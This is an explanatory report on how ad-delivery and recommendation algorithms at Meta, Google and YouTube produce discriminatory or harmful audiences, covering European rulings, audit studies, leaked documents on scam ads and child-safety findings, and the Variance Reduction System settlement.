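### The Dutch and French rulings

Global Witness used a simpler test, running each set of job ads for two days in France and the Netherlands, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries Global Witness tested, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

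These ads are weaker evidence against the relevance objection than the pairs that Imana and colleagues chose, because a mechanic and a preschool teacher need different training. They still led to two official findings against Meta, largely because of the rules on the burden of proof.

Under Dutch equal treatment law, a person who complains of discrimination need only present facts that suggest it. The other side must then prove that it did not break the law. Law & More's *Discrimination in recruitment* says that in hiring cases an opaque procedure can contribute to a presumption of discrimination but can't create one by itself. A complaint based only on the secrecy of Facebook's algorithm would probably have failed, but Global Witness also had measurements of whom the algorithm had chosen.

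The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this approach on February 18, 2025, in Opinion 2025-17. Global Witness had brought the case with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. Their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira describe the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated showing job ads to users as a service, so equal treatment law applied to Meta's Irish subsidiary. It accepted that the test ads created a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. It found that Meta had not refuted this presumption.

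Meta acknowledged that a user's gender could be an input to the algorithm, and it did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute concluded that Meta had a duty to monitor and counteract stereotyping by its algorithm, and had not shown that it did so. This finding doesn't establish what the model had learned, or whether its predictions about mechanics and teachers were wrong. It is still reasonable to put the burden of proof on Meta, since Meta has the click records and can run its own tests, while Global Witness had only the reports that any advertiser gets.

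Meta declined to comment on the ruling, according to Dotto's CNN article *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In 2023 it had told CNN that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the complaint was about how the ads were delivered. Meta had changed its delivery algorithm for job ads in the United States, and a Global Witness campaigner called it "outrageous" that the company had not done the same elsewhere.

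According to Dotto, the Dutch ruling is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. A Dutch lawyer told her that it could also lead to fines from the country's data protection regulator. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* overstates the ruling's force by describing it as an order to change the algorithm.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Global Witness had brought the case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The watchdog found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender and that this was indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the finding in November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's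 ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

The French body recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make their job ads non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. It gave Meta three months to outline what it would do, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. Unlike a court order, a recommendation puts pressure on a company without compelling it to act. The two rulings therefore establish that a black-box test can be enough to demand an explanation from a platform, but neither could force Meta to change its system.

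### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has a comparable doctrine called disparate impact. A practice can count as discrimination if its results differ significantly by race, sex or another protected trait, whatever the cause. Whoever is responsible then has to justify the practice. Imana and colleagues chose this doctrine for their college tests because an outsider can measure results but can't see Meta's reasons. They argue that Meta may have to justify the racial difference in who saw the ads or change its algorithms.

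On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority. The order makes the US government less likely to act on evidence from paired ads. An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so private plaintiffs can still sue where a statute allows such claims. But they would have to pay for the case themselves and would lack a federal agency's power to demand Meta's records.

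### Choosing a comparison and a standard of harm

To argue that a skewed audience is harmful, an auditor has to say whom the audience should have resembled, who is worse off, and why interest, skill or price doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. When Global Witness advertised a psychologist's job in India, 39% of the people who saw the ad were women. That is a skew towards men compared with an even split, but a skew towards women if they made up only 30% of the Indian users who were online and eligible to see the ad. A paired ad would help to settle the question.

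Even a correct count of eligible users may be the wrong comparison for a public service. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke wanted its business advice to reach men and women in proportion to the state's population, regardless of who was searching Google. An ad's audience could match the platform's eligible users exactly and still fall short of that goal. Corpus and Koenecke point out that anti-discrimination law doesn't cover skewed delivery of ads for public benefits, so a lawful audience may still leave people without help they need.

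Baumann and colleagues give the example of a California campaign for a food benefit that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers. They note that these viewers cost more to reach, so spending more of a fixed budget on them would reduce the total number of people who learned about the benefit. An auditor who measured harm by the gap between language groups would favour that change, but one who counted the eligible families that never heard of the benefit might oppose it, unless Spanish-speaking families were much less likely than others to hear of it elsewhere.

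Showing an ad to equal proportions of men and women can also hide a loss. In another of Baumann and colleagues' simulations, men and women were equally likely to click on a job ad, but the platform could earn much more by showing women something else. When the researchers required equal delivery, the most profitable solution was to show the ad to fewer men and no more women. When they also required the total number of showings to stay constant, more women saw the ad, at the platform's expense. An auditor who checked only the proportions of men and women would have passed both versions.

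## Evidence from ordinary use and from internal documents

Researchers who place test ads choose in advance which feature of the ad to vary and which groups of viewers to compare. They also can't ethically run a real scam ad to see who receives it. Evidence about scams and other harmful content has instead come from recording what platforms show people in ordinary use and from companies' internal documents.

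### What 132 people saw on Facebook

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, paid Facebook users to let them record the ads on their screens. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and through ads on Facebook. Participants had to use Facebook on a desktop or laptop for at least ten minutes a day, without an ad blocker. The researchers tried to balance race, gender, age and education, but they had trouble recruiting and keeping some groups. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 132 counted as active because they supplied at least 30 ads over three months. Only 16 of the active participants were Hispanic, and two-thirds were born in 1980 or later.

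Between November 2021 and September 2022, a browser extension collected 88,509 different ads, along with Facebook's explanation of how each advertiser had chosen its audience. The researchers took a random sample of up to 200 ads per person per month, 32,587 in all. They sorted the first two months' ads by hand, and two students they had trained sorted the rest.

The coders classed an ad as deceptive if it made a fraudulent offer or a misleading claim, such as a guaranteed monthly income. They checked by visiting the advertised website and reading reviews of the business. They classed an ad as clickbait if it withheld information to attract clicks or used sensational content. Of the two other categories, one covered products that Facebook's rules appeared to prohibit, and the other covered sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. In monthly surveys, participants disliked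 44% to 50% of the ads in these four categories, compared with 29% of ordinary ads, so the researchers called the four categories "problematic".

Problematic ads made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw, but some people saw far more of them than others. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of all showings of deceptive ads, while 60 received the same share of ordinary ads. Chance probably accounts for some of this concentration, because the sample contained only 542 different deceptive ads, or about four per person.

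Age explained part of the difference. Among participants born before 1980, the share of problematic ads was 5.1 percentage points higher than among younger people of the same gender, race and education. Deceptive ads accounted for 1.1 of those points and clickbait for 1.7. In the researchers' baseline group (younger white men without a degree), about 0.8% of ads were deceptive and 1.2% were clickbait, so the older participants' exposure to both was more than twice as high. Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait than white or Asian participants. Women saw fewer problematic ads than men, mostly because they saw fewer financial ads, a category that included savings accounts as well as expensive loans.

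Advertisers could have caused the age difference through targeting. About half of all the ads used some form of age targeting, and advertisers behind deceptive ads and clickbait included older people more often than ordinary advertisers did. To separate delivery from targeting, Ali and colleagues looked only at ads whose advertisers had kept Facebook's default audience of all 267 million adult users in the United States. Twenty-two percent of the problematic ads used this default. Among all ads that used it, the share of problematic ads was 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants, and the share of clickbait was 4.1 points higher. These advertisers had not excluded anyone by age, so the difference must have arisen in delivery.

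The results for race and ethnicity are less certain. Among ads with default targeting, Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads, but the difference across all ads was not significant. The 2.8-point result depends on 16 people and is one of 36 estimates that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. At the 1% level, 36 independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time. The researchers also concluded that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. But the estimated difference was 1.3 points for all ads and 1.1 points for ads with default targeting. The second estimate is almost as large but much less precise, so its lack of statistical significance is little evidence that the effect disappeared.

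Default targeting removes the advertiser's choice of audience, but it leaves other possible causes. Some advertisers may have paid more to win the auctions for older people, which the researchers could not check because they could not see the ads' budgets. Older participants may also have clicked on clickbait more often, in which case Facebook could have been responding to their clicks without using their age. The study's models did not include clicks, so the group that Facebook had learned to recognise may have been people who click on such ads, many of whom happened to be older.

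### People who click on scams

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents in a story that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match ads to a user's interests.

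A click predictor would probably have this effect. When someone clicks on an ad for a fake investment, the predictor raises its estimate of how likely that person is to click on similar ads. It also raises its estimates for people with similar histories, including some who have never clicked on a scam.

The model thus learns a category of people who are susceptible to scams, which nobody at Meta had to define or name. The category may also include people with a sensible interest in investing. If a fraudster asks Meta to find buyers instead of clicks, and reports each victim's payment as a sale, the model is optimized directly to find people who will pay the fraudster.

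Meta's way of discouraging suspected fraudsters may narrow the group further. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win an auction, a policy it called "penalty bids". Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click and the competing ad is worth 2.5 cents per view. Of 1,000 viewers, 100 have a 3% chance of clicking and 900 have a 1.5% chance. The scam ad is worth 6 cents per view for the first group and 3 cents for the second, so it wins every auction. If the penalty halves those values to 3 cents and 1.5 cents, the ad wins only the auctions for the first group. It then reaches 90% fewer people, all of them from the most susceptible group.

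That example is invented, and the reporting doesn't show whether the real policy had this effect. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the policy began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Both results are consistent with the example, because neither shows whose exposure fell.

Stone said the documents presented "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. When Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, Meta replied that the Reuters report "distorts our motives", according to Fortune (2026). The Miami Herald quoted the company as saying it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the previous year and would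 fight the case. These replies dispute claims about Meta's motives and the size of the problem, but they don't address whether clicking on one scam ad brings more.

The claim about clicks is plausible, but Horwitz gives no figure for how many more scam ads such a person sees. It is also unclear whether Meta's staff measured the effect or inferred it from their knowledge of the system.

Several lawsuits repeat the claim without adding much evidence. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes Reuters, then argues from Meta's own descriptions of its ad models that someone who engages with a cryptocurrency scam will see others. A Virgin Islands suit, *Commissioner of the Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs v. Meta Platforms* (2025), goes further and alleges that Meta's algorithms direct each scam to the people most vulnerable to it, but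 its footnote cites the same Reuters article. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's suit also relied on the Reuters reporting. The three governments' allegations therefore rest largely on one set of leaked documents.

A class action from November 2026 concerns a narrower group, people who had lost money to cryptocurrency scams. It alleges that Meta steered them towards fraudulent offers to recover the money (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). The allegation has not yet been proven, but if it is true, the system had learned to recognise fraud victims.

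### Recommendations involving children

In 2019, Jonas Kaiser, Yaso Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch found a harmful grouping on YouTube by accident. They were studying the platform's impact in Brazil, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *On YouTube’s Digital Playground* (2019). Their server followed YouTube's recommendations thousands of times and mapped where they led, Gizmodo explained. They found that YouTube's system had gathered innocent home videos of children, posted by unrelated families, and was recommending them to people who watched similar videos. In many cases, the recommendations followed sexual content.

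The New York Times' *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles* described one such video, which a girl near Rio de Janeiro had made with a friend. Her mother was not concerned about the video until it had 400,000 views.

A moderator checking these videos one at a time would have had little reason to object to any of them. The harm came from grouping them and from the audience YouTube found for them. YouTube could have grouped them solely because the same people watched them, and an accurate label such as "family videos" would have hidden the problem.

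YouTube said it would limit recommendations of videos it judged to put children at risk, but it would not stop recommending videos of children altogether because that would reduce creators' traffic, according to techyes' *YouTube won’t stop recommending videos with children, despite pedophilia problem*. Max Fisher, a New York Times reporter, said YouTube's system stopped linking the videos immediately after the newspaper contacted the company. YouTube first called the timing a coincidence and then said the events might be related, according to Mediaite's *NY Times Report Finds Youtube’s Algorithm May Have Driven Users to Videos*. After the change, nobody could repeat the test on the same system.

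In 2023, Stanford University researchers investigated networks of accounts that advertised illegal sexual material, apparently produced by minors. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* names Instagram as the most important platform for these networks, partly because its recommendation algorithms helped connect buyers and sellers. Account suggestions are meant to group people with a shared interest, and they did so here too. This outcome was not inevitable, since the Stanford researchers described Twitter's recommendation algorithm as "more conservative", according to a letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023).

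Meta set up a task force in response. It said it had taken down 27 pedophile networks in two years and was working to stop its systems from recommending potentially predatory adults to one another, according to a copy of the Wall Street Journal's report, *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network*. The full scale of the problem was "hard for anyone outside Meta to measure precisely", according to the report as quoted in MediaPost's *Latest Instagram Crisis*.

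Meta had measured part of it four years earlier. In May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission presented an internal Meta document from 2019 in court. Meta's staff had identified accounts that behaved in a predatory way towards children, which they called "groomers", and had counted the accounts that Instagram suggested those users follow. *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (Griffin and Wagner, Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that minors made up 27% of these suggestions, compared with 7% of the suggestions to all adults, and that Instagram recommended two million minors' accounts to these users over three months. PYMNTS reports that 22% of the recommendations led to follow requests.

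These figures are much better evidence than the claim about scam clicks, because they include a comparison group and a measure of what happened next. The flagged accounts had probably already followed or searched for minors, and the recommender may have responded by suggesting more of them. The 27% would then be partly a result of the users' own behaviour, but the recommender learned from that behaviour and helped them continue it. Meta evidently had a label for these adults in its safety work, while its recommender treated their interest in children much like any other interest.

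Witness testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) cited unsealed records and put the rate at "nearly four times" that for other adults. This is probably the same 2019 finding, since 27% is 3.9 times 7%. A separate court filing by New Mexico, which Fortune (2024) described, quoted staff messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021. These documents showed that Meta knew of the dangers of its "people you may know" feature, which recommended connections between adults and children.

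The large sums that courts and states obtained from Meta in 2026 are limited evidence about these recommendations, because neither the New Mexico case nor the multistate settlement required a court to decide what Instagram's recommender had learned about predatory adults. A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the mental health harms of its apps, and a judge then ordered the company to pay another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Meta said it would appeal and accused its critics of making "claims that misrepresent the facts", The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports. In August, Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $17.1 billion with a coalition of 47 states and several other jurisdictions. The Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha, coalition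 announce largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) describes claims about addictive design and harm to young users' mental health.

### What panels and documents leave out

A panel records what real people see, including ads that no researcher would have thought to place. But it can't easily separate the platform's behaviour from the participants' own. Someone who clicks on many scams will see more of them, and someone whom Facebook shows more scams has more chances to click. A panel that recorded clicks could show which came first, but not whether the click caused the later ads, because the person's interests might have changed just before it. Only Meta could settle the question, by ignoring clicks on suspected scams for a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves see next.

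An automated crawler, such as the server in the YouTube study, has the opposite problem. It has no interests of its own, so the links it finds come from the system, but it can't measure how many people follow them. According to Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, a later study of extremist videos found that YouTube's recommendations did not necessarily draw users in, possibly because of changes the company made in 2019. The children's videos' view counts made it more likely that people were following the recommendations, though they didn't show how each viewer had arrived.

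Internal documents can contain comparisons that outsiders cannot make, such as the one between predatory accounts and other adults. They also show what a company knew and when. But the person who leaks a document or presents it in court usually wants to prove something, and will leave out documents that contradict it. Meta's complaint about a "selective view" is therefore reasonable in principle. It would be more convincing if the company published the other documents, which only it can do.

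Internal documents are selective even before anyone leaks them, because staff write about problems they have noticed and decided to measure. A company may therefore have no documents about a harmful category it has never looked for. Documents can also take years to become public. Meta's executives shared the figures on predatory accounts in June 2019, and the public learned of them almost six years later.

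### Why audits by race and gender missed these groups

The paired tests of job, housing and college ads compared audiences by gender and race, which the law protects and which researchers could measure with Facebook's reports and voter records. Neither source identifies people who have clicked on a scam. The panel study did examine scams, but it compared people only by demographic traits and by how much they knew about privacy settings. Ali and colleagues note that they did not investigate, for example, whether people with gambling addictions saw more gambling ads.

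An audit by age might have detected a sign of the problem but suggested the wrong remedy. Suppose 150 of 1,000 older people and 50 of 1,000 younger people are susceptible to a scam, and the platform shows it only to those 200. An auditor would notice that 75% of the audience is older. The platform could then pass the audit by showing the scam to 50 susceptible people from each age group, although every viewer would still be likely to fall for it.

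Outsiders can design a test for a category only once somebody suspects that it exists. For example, researchers could recruit people who have clicked on scam ads and similar people who have not, and upload the two lists to Facebook as separate audiences. They could then show each audience a harmless ad in the style of a scam and a plain ad for the same thing. If the scam-style ad did better than the plain one only among people who had clicked on scams, that would be evidence that the platform was acting on the category.

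The audits of job and college ads also looked for harm only among people who saw or missed an ad. When YouTube recommended a family's home video to the wrong audience, the person at risk was the child in the video, who might not have been using YouTube at all. Comparing viewers by race or gender would not have revealed that risk. The number of views frightened the mother in Brazil.

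## What happened when platforms tried to repair the problem

When a platform tries to repair a harmful system, the result is evidence of where the system kept the harmful category. If deleting a menu entry or an input ends the harm, the category was probably there. If the harm continues, the system has another way to make the same distinction.

Facebook's removals in 2017 worked in a narrow sense, because the category "Jew hater" could do harm only if an advertiser selected it, and after the deletion nobody could. But other offensive categories had different origins, and reporters were still finding them two years later.

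Restricting advertisers' choices has a similar limit. Facebook's targeting restrictions applied to Kaplan and colleagues' job ads, yet the face in the picture still affected who saw them.

### Taking gender out of a similarity tool

A 2019 legal settlement led to a more informative test, because Facebook removed inputs from an algorithm. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, and others had sued Facebook over housing ads. Facebook agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, its tool for finding people similar to a seed group, for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and the profile field "interested in". It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and online activity.

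Facebook kept the original tool for other ads, so outsiders could give both versions the same seed group and compare the results. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, did this with lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, ranging from all women to all men. They used each tool to create an audience equal to 1% of the US population and showed these audiences a plain ad for Google Search.

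When the seed group was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people the ad reached through the original tool and 91.2% through Special Ad Audiences. When the seed group was all men, men made up over 99% through the original tool and over 95% through Special Ad Audiences. The share of women therefore differed between the two seed groups by more than 95 percentage points with the original tool and more than 86 with Special Ad Audiences. If the deletion had removed all information about gender, the two seed groups would have produced similar audiences.

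The results for age were much the same. Both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22 when the seed group was aged 18 to 24, and between 57 and 63 when it was aged 65 and over.

Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day. In their example, Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 81,000 people on a large list of white voters from North Carolina. It could reach 397,000 people in a lookalike audience, or 360,000 if the advertiser excluded everyone on the white list. The lookalike audience therefore contained about 37,000 of the 81,000 white voters, or 46%. Repeating the calculation with a list of Black voters showed whether the tool had favoured one group:

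| Seed group | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, the repaired tool was proportionally more skewed than the original, but when the researchers repeated the test with 20 different seed lists for each race, it was slightly less skewed. They knew the race only of people on the North Carolina lists, a small part of each audience, so they call the result suggestive. A test of political affiliation, which had the same limitation, found similar skews. From a seed group of Democrats, the original tool included 51.6% of the listed Democrats and 31.8% of the Republicans, and the repaired tool included 42.2% and 25.8%, so the ratio between the parties hardly changed.

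The researchers also tried the tool as an employer might, by looking for people who resembled existing staff, in this case Facebook's own. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They then targeted a general job ad at a Special Ad audience based on those employees. Men made up 88% of the people it reached, compared with 54% when the seed group was random. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15% for the random group.

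The settlement allowed the tool to consider profession, which may explain some of this, since many Facebook employees do similar work and many of them are men. Profession is much less likely to explain the results for the voter lists, whose members had only gender, age, race or party in common.

Deletion failed because, as described earlier, many weak proxies together can replace a missing field. Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly. This also matters for the law. In August 2019 the US housing department proposed letting companies accused of discrimination by algorithm defend themselves by showing that no important input was a close substitute for a protected trait. A company could examine its inputs one at a time, find no close substitute, and still have a tool that rebuilt an all-female audience.

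Even a perfect repair of the similarity tool would not have changed how ads were delivered. The researchers ran two more job ads to the audience built from the random seed group. The people reached by the ad for supermarket jobs were 72% female, and those reached by the ad for artificial intelligence jobs were 66% male.

### Correcting the audience instead of the inputs

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its delivery algorithms relied partly on traits the Act protects. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the highest penalty the Act then allowed, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. It also stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct ad delivery.

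The VRS works on the outcome of ad delivery by trying to keep each ad's variance low, so that each group's share of the ad's impressions (the delivery ratio) stays close to its share of all impressions among eligible people (the eligible ratio).

For race, Meta uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 15% Black and 55% white, and the audience it reaches is 5% Black and 65% white, with the other two groups unchanged. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Black users' share has fallen by two-thirds, but the ad still meets a 10% limit. Google's screen for its browser cohorts had the same weakness, because it also measured differences in percentage points.

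When an ad's audience drifts from the eligible ratio, the VRS changes the ad's chances in later auctions by multiplying the part of its value that comes from the advertiser's bid:

Total bid = Advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + Quality bid

Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser bid of 3 cents and a quality bid of 1 cent. Its total of 4 cents loses to the best rival ad, which is worth 4.6 cents. Multiplying the advertiser bid by 1.3 raises the total to 4.9 cents, and the housing ad wins. Timmaraju and colleagues set the upward multiplier high enough to have put a housing ad in first place in about 40% of past auctions. They also tested a downward multiplier for viewers from groups that had already received more than their share.

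One controller determines whether to raise the bid to improve gender balance, and another does the same for racial balance. If their outputs differ, the system doesn't raise the bid.

### How the controller tells viewers apart

Each controller receives an embedding of the viewer instead of the viewer's gender or race. Meta produces the embedding with a model trained on clicks and excludes inputs that contain protected traits or derive directly from them.

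The training method suggests that the controller learns to estimate a viewer's gender from that embedding. To protect privacy, Meta counts impressions by gender only in batches and adds random noise to the counts. Suppose women have seen too little of an ad, and seven of the next batch of ten impressions go to women and three to men. The batch's score is 7 − 3 = 4. The controller receives the ten embeddings and the score, but not the viewers' genders. It must give each embedding a number so that the ten numbers add up to about 4. Over many batches, the most accurate way to do this is to give a number near +1 to viewers who are probably women and near −1 to viewers who are probably men.

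If the controller manages this, the embedding probably carries information about gender and, by the same reasoning, about race. This is an inference, because the results Timmaraju and colleagues report measure the make-up of audiences, not how well the embedding predicts a viewer's gender. A controller could also correct part of the gender imbalance without any information about viewers' gender. Women often cost more to reach, so raising the bid for everyone whenever women were underrepresented would bring in more of them. It is harder to see how this could balance four racial groups.

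In a two-week test on live ads, the version that could both raise and lower bids cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. The version that could only raise bids cut it by 54% for gender and 30% for estimated race.

The VRS therefore differs from deleting an input because it leaves the learned category in place. It probably depends on that category, since the controller needs some way to recognise the viewers an ad has missed. If Meta somehow removed every trace of gender from the embedding, the controller could no longer correct for gender in this way, but the models that predict clicks might still use their other inputs to sort people by gender.

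### What the settlement required

In January 2023, the parties agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within each limit, a measure called coverage. By the end of that year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by gender and for 81.0% by estimated race. Those two targets apply to ads with at least 1,000 impressions. Imana and colleagues list the full set:

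| Impressions per ad | Trait | Ads that must be within 10% | Ads that must be within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Gender | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 | Gender | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| At least 1,000 | Estimated race | 81.0% | 61.0% |

A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked whether Meta met the targets. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the number of impressions each housing ad had received from each group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage. This would catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but not in its counts. The Justice Department had announced that Meta must provide any information necessary to verify compliance, but Imana and colleagues found that Guidehouse worked from Meta's aggregate figures, ran no test ads and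 received no data on costs.

Meta could also have met the targets without helping many people. The settlement measures variance by impressions, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no gender variance. Coverage is the share of ads that meet the standard, regardless of how many impressions each ad receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta, the most-viewed 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could leave the most-viewed 19% uncorrected, meet its 81% target for race, and apply the correction to only about a fifth of impressions. Imana and colleagues say the terms permit this but do not claim that Meta did it.

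A third gap is that the terms allow levelling down, or closing the difference between two groups by giving the better-served group less. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, cutting the men to 400 makes the audience equal without showing the ad to any more women. Baumann and colleagues had found this outcome in simulations, and the VRS may have been producing it with real ads.

### Running the same ad with and without the correction

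Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by running pairs of identical ads and declaring only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on. None of the ads were actually for housing, because Meta might have rejected an undeclared housing ad but seemed to accept other ads declared as housing. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. The researchers ran every pair on three different sets of voters for each trait, which made 36 comparisons.

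Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. There was less variance by gender to correct, as it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the VRS.

Those figures depend on an estimate of the eligible ratio, which only Meta can calculate. The researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads, which were 42% Black and 45% male. This is partly circular, because comparing the corrected ads with their own average tends to make their variance look small. But a separate check supports the estimate. Facebook had matched more of the white voters and more of the women on the lists to accounts, so the audiences available to the ads were about 43% Black and 45% male.

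On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. For the hair product, which the researchers expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, they also compared the number of people reached in each group. In four of the six comparisons, the ad with the VRS levelled down, reaching fewer people in both groups. Six comparisons are few, and the two ads in each pair ran to different voters and may have faced different competition. The cost increase across all 36 comparisons is stronger evidence. Advertisers paid for the correction here, whereas the platform bore the cost of equal delivery in Baumann and colleagues' model.

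Declaring an ad as housing might also change something other than the VRS, so the experiment measures the effect of everything Meta does to such ads, which is the relevant comparison for an advertiser.

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. The researchers tested this by declaring the hair product ad under each category in turn:

| Declared as | Black share of impressions |
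|---|---|
| Nothing (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

The same system could evidently correct the skew, but did so only where a court could enforce a target. A test of one ad on three audiences can't establish how Meta treats job ads in general. But Meta publishes no coverage target for job ads, so nobody outside the company can say what the voluntary version is supposed to achieve.

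### Splitting the budget

At least part of the extra cost came from the way Meta had built its correction, rather than from balancing the audience itself. Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign under the VRS with four $5 campaigns for the same ad, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group they measured, at a lower cost per person.

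Most advertisers couldn't copy this method. Meta doesn't let them target housing or job ads by gender, and they rarely know the race of the people on their lists, which these researchers got from voter records. Meta could split the budget for them, using the same estimates of race that it uses for the VRS. The experiment compared splitting only with the VRS, so it did not establish whether splitting costs more than leaving an ad uncorrected.

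Corpus and Koenecke made that second comparison on Google Search, with the state agency that was advertising help for new businesses. They also had to account for users whose gender Google labels "unknown". An advertiser can include these users when targeting men or women but can't target them alone, so separate campaigns for only men and only women would miss them. People with low incomes may be more likely to be in this group because they leave fewer traces online, and non-binary people may be too. A campaign could therefore balance men and women while excluding some of the people a public service most wants to reach.

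The researchers' solution was to alternate between two arrangements. In one, a campaign for women ran alongside a campaign for men and unknown users. In the other, a campaign for men ran alongside one for women and unknown users. They gave each side half the budget. The agency had two original campaigns, one set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise useful actions on its website, and the researchers split both. The table shows men's share among users with a known gender:

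| Measure | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, clicks campaign | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Impressions, clicks campaign | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Impressions, website-actions campaign | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

When the agency split its budget between campaigns that each targeted one gender, it spent almost exactly half on each. But women cost more to reach, so equal spending still bought more impressions among men. The campaign for website actions had leaned slightly towards women, and splitting its budget made it lean towards men instead.

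Including unknown users barely changed the clicks campaign's audience. The difference between 55.0% and 54.7% is well within the margin of error. The original campaigns also ran from April to November 2024 and the split ones for six weeks in early 2025, so a change in who was searching could explain such a small difference. Costs differed more clearly. Impressions were cheapest in the original campaigns, more expensive when the campaigns included unknown users and most expensive when they targeted one gender only. Corpus and Koenecke recommend including unknown users as a compromise. That seems reasonable for an agency that mainly wants to include people without a label, but on this evidence it is a weak remedy for skew.

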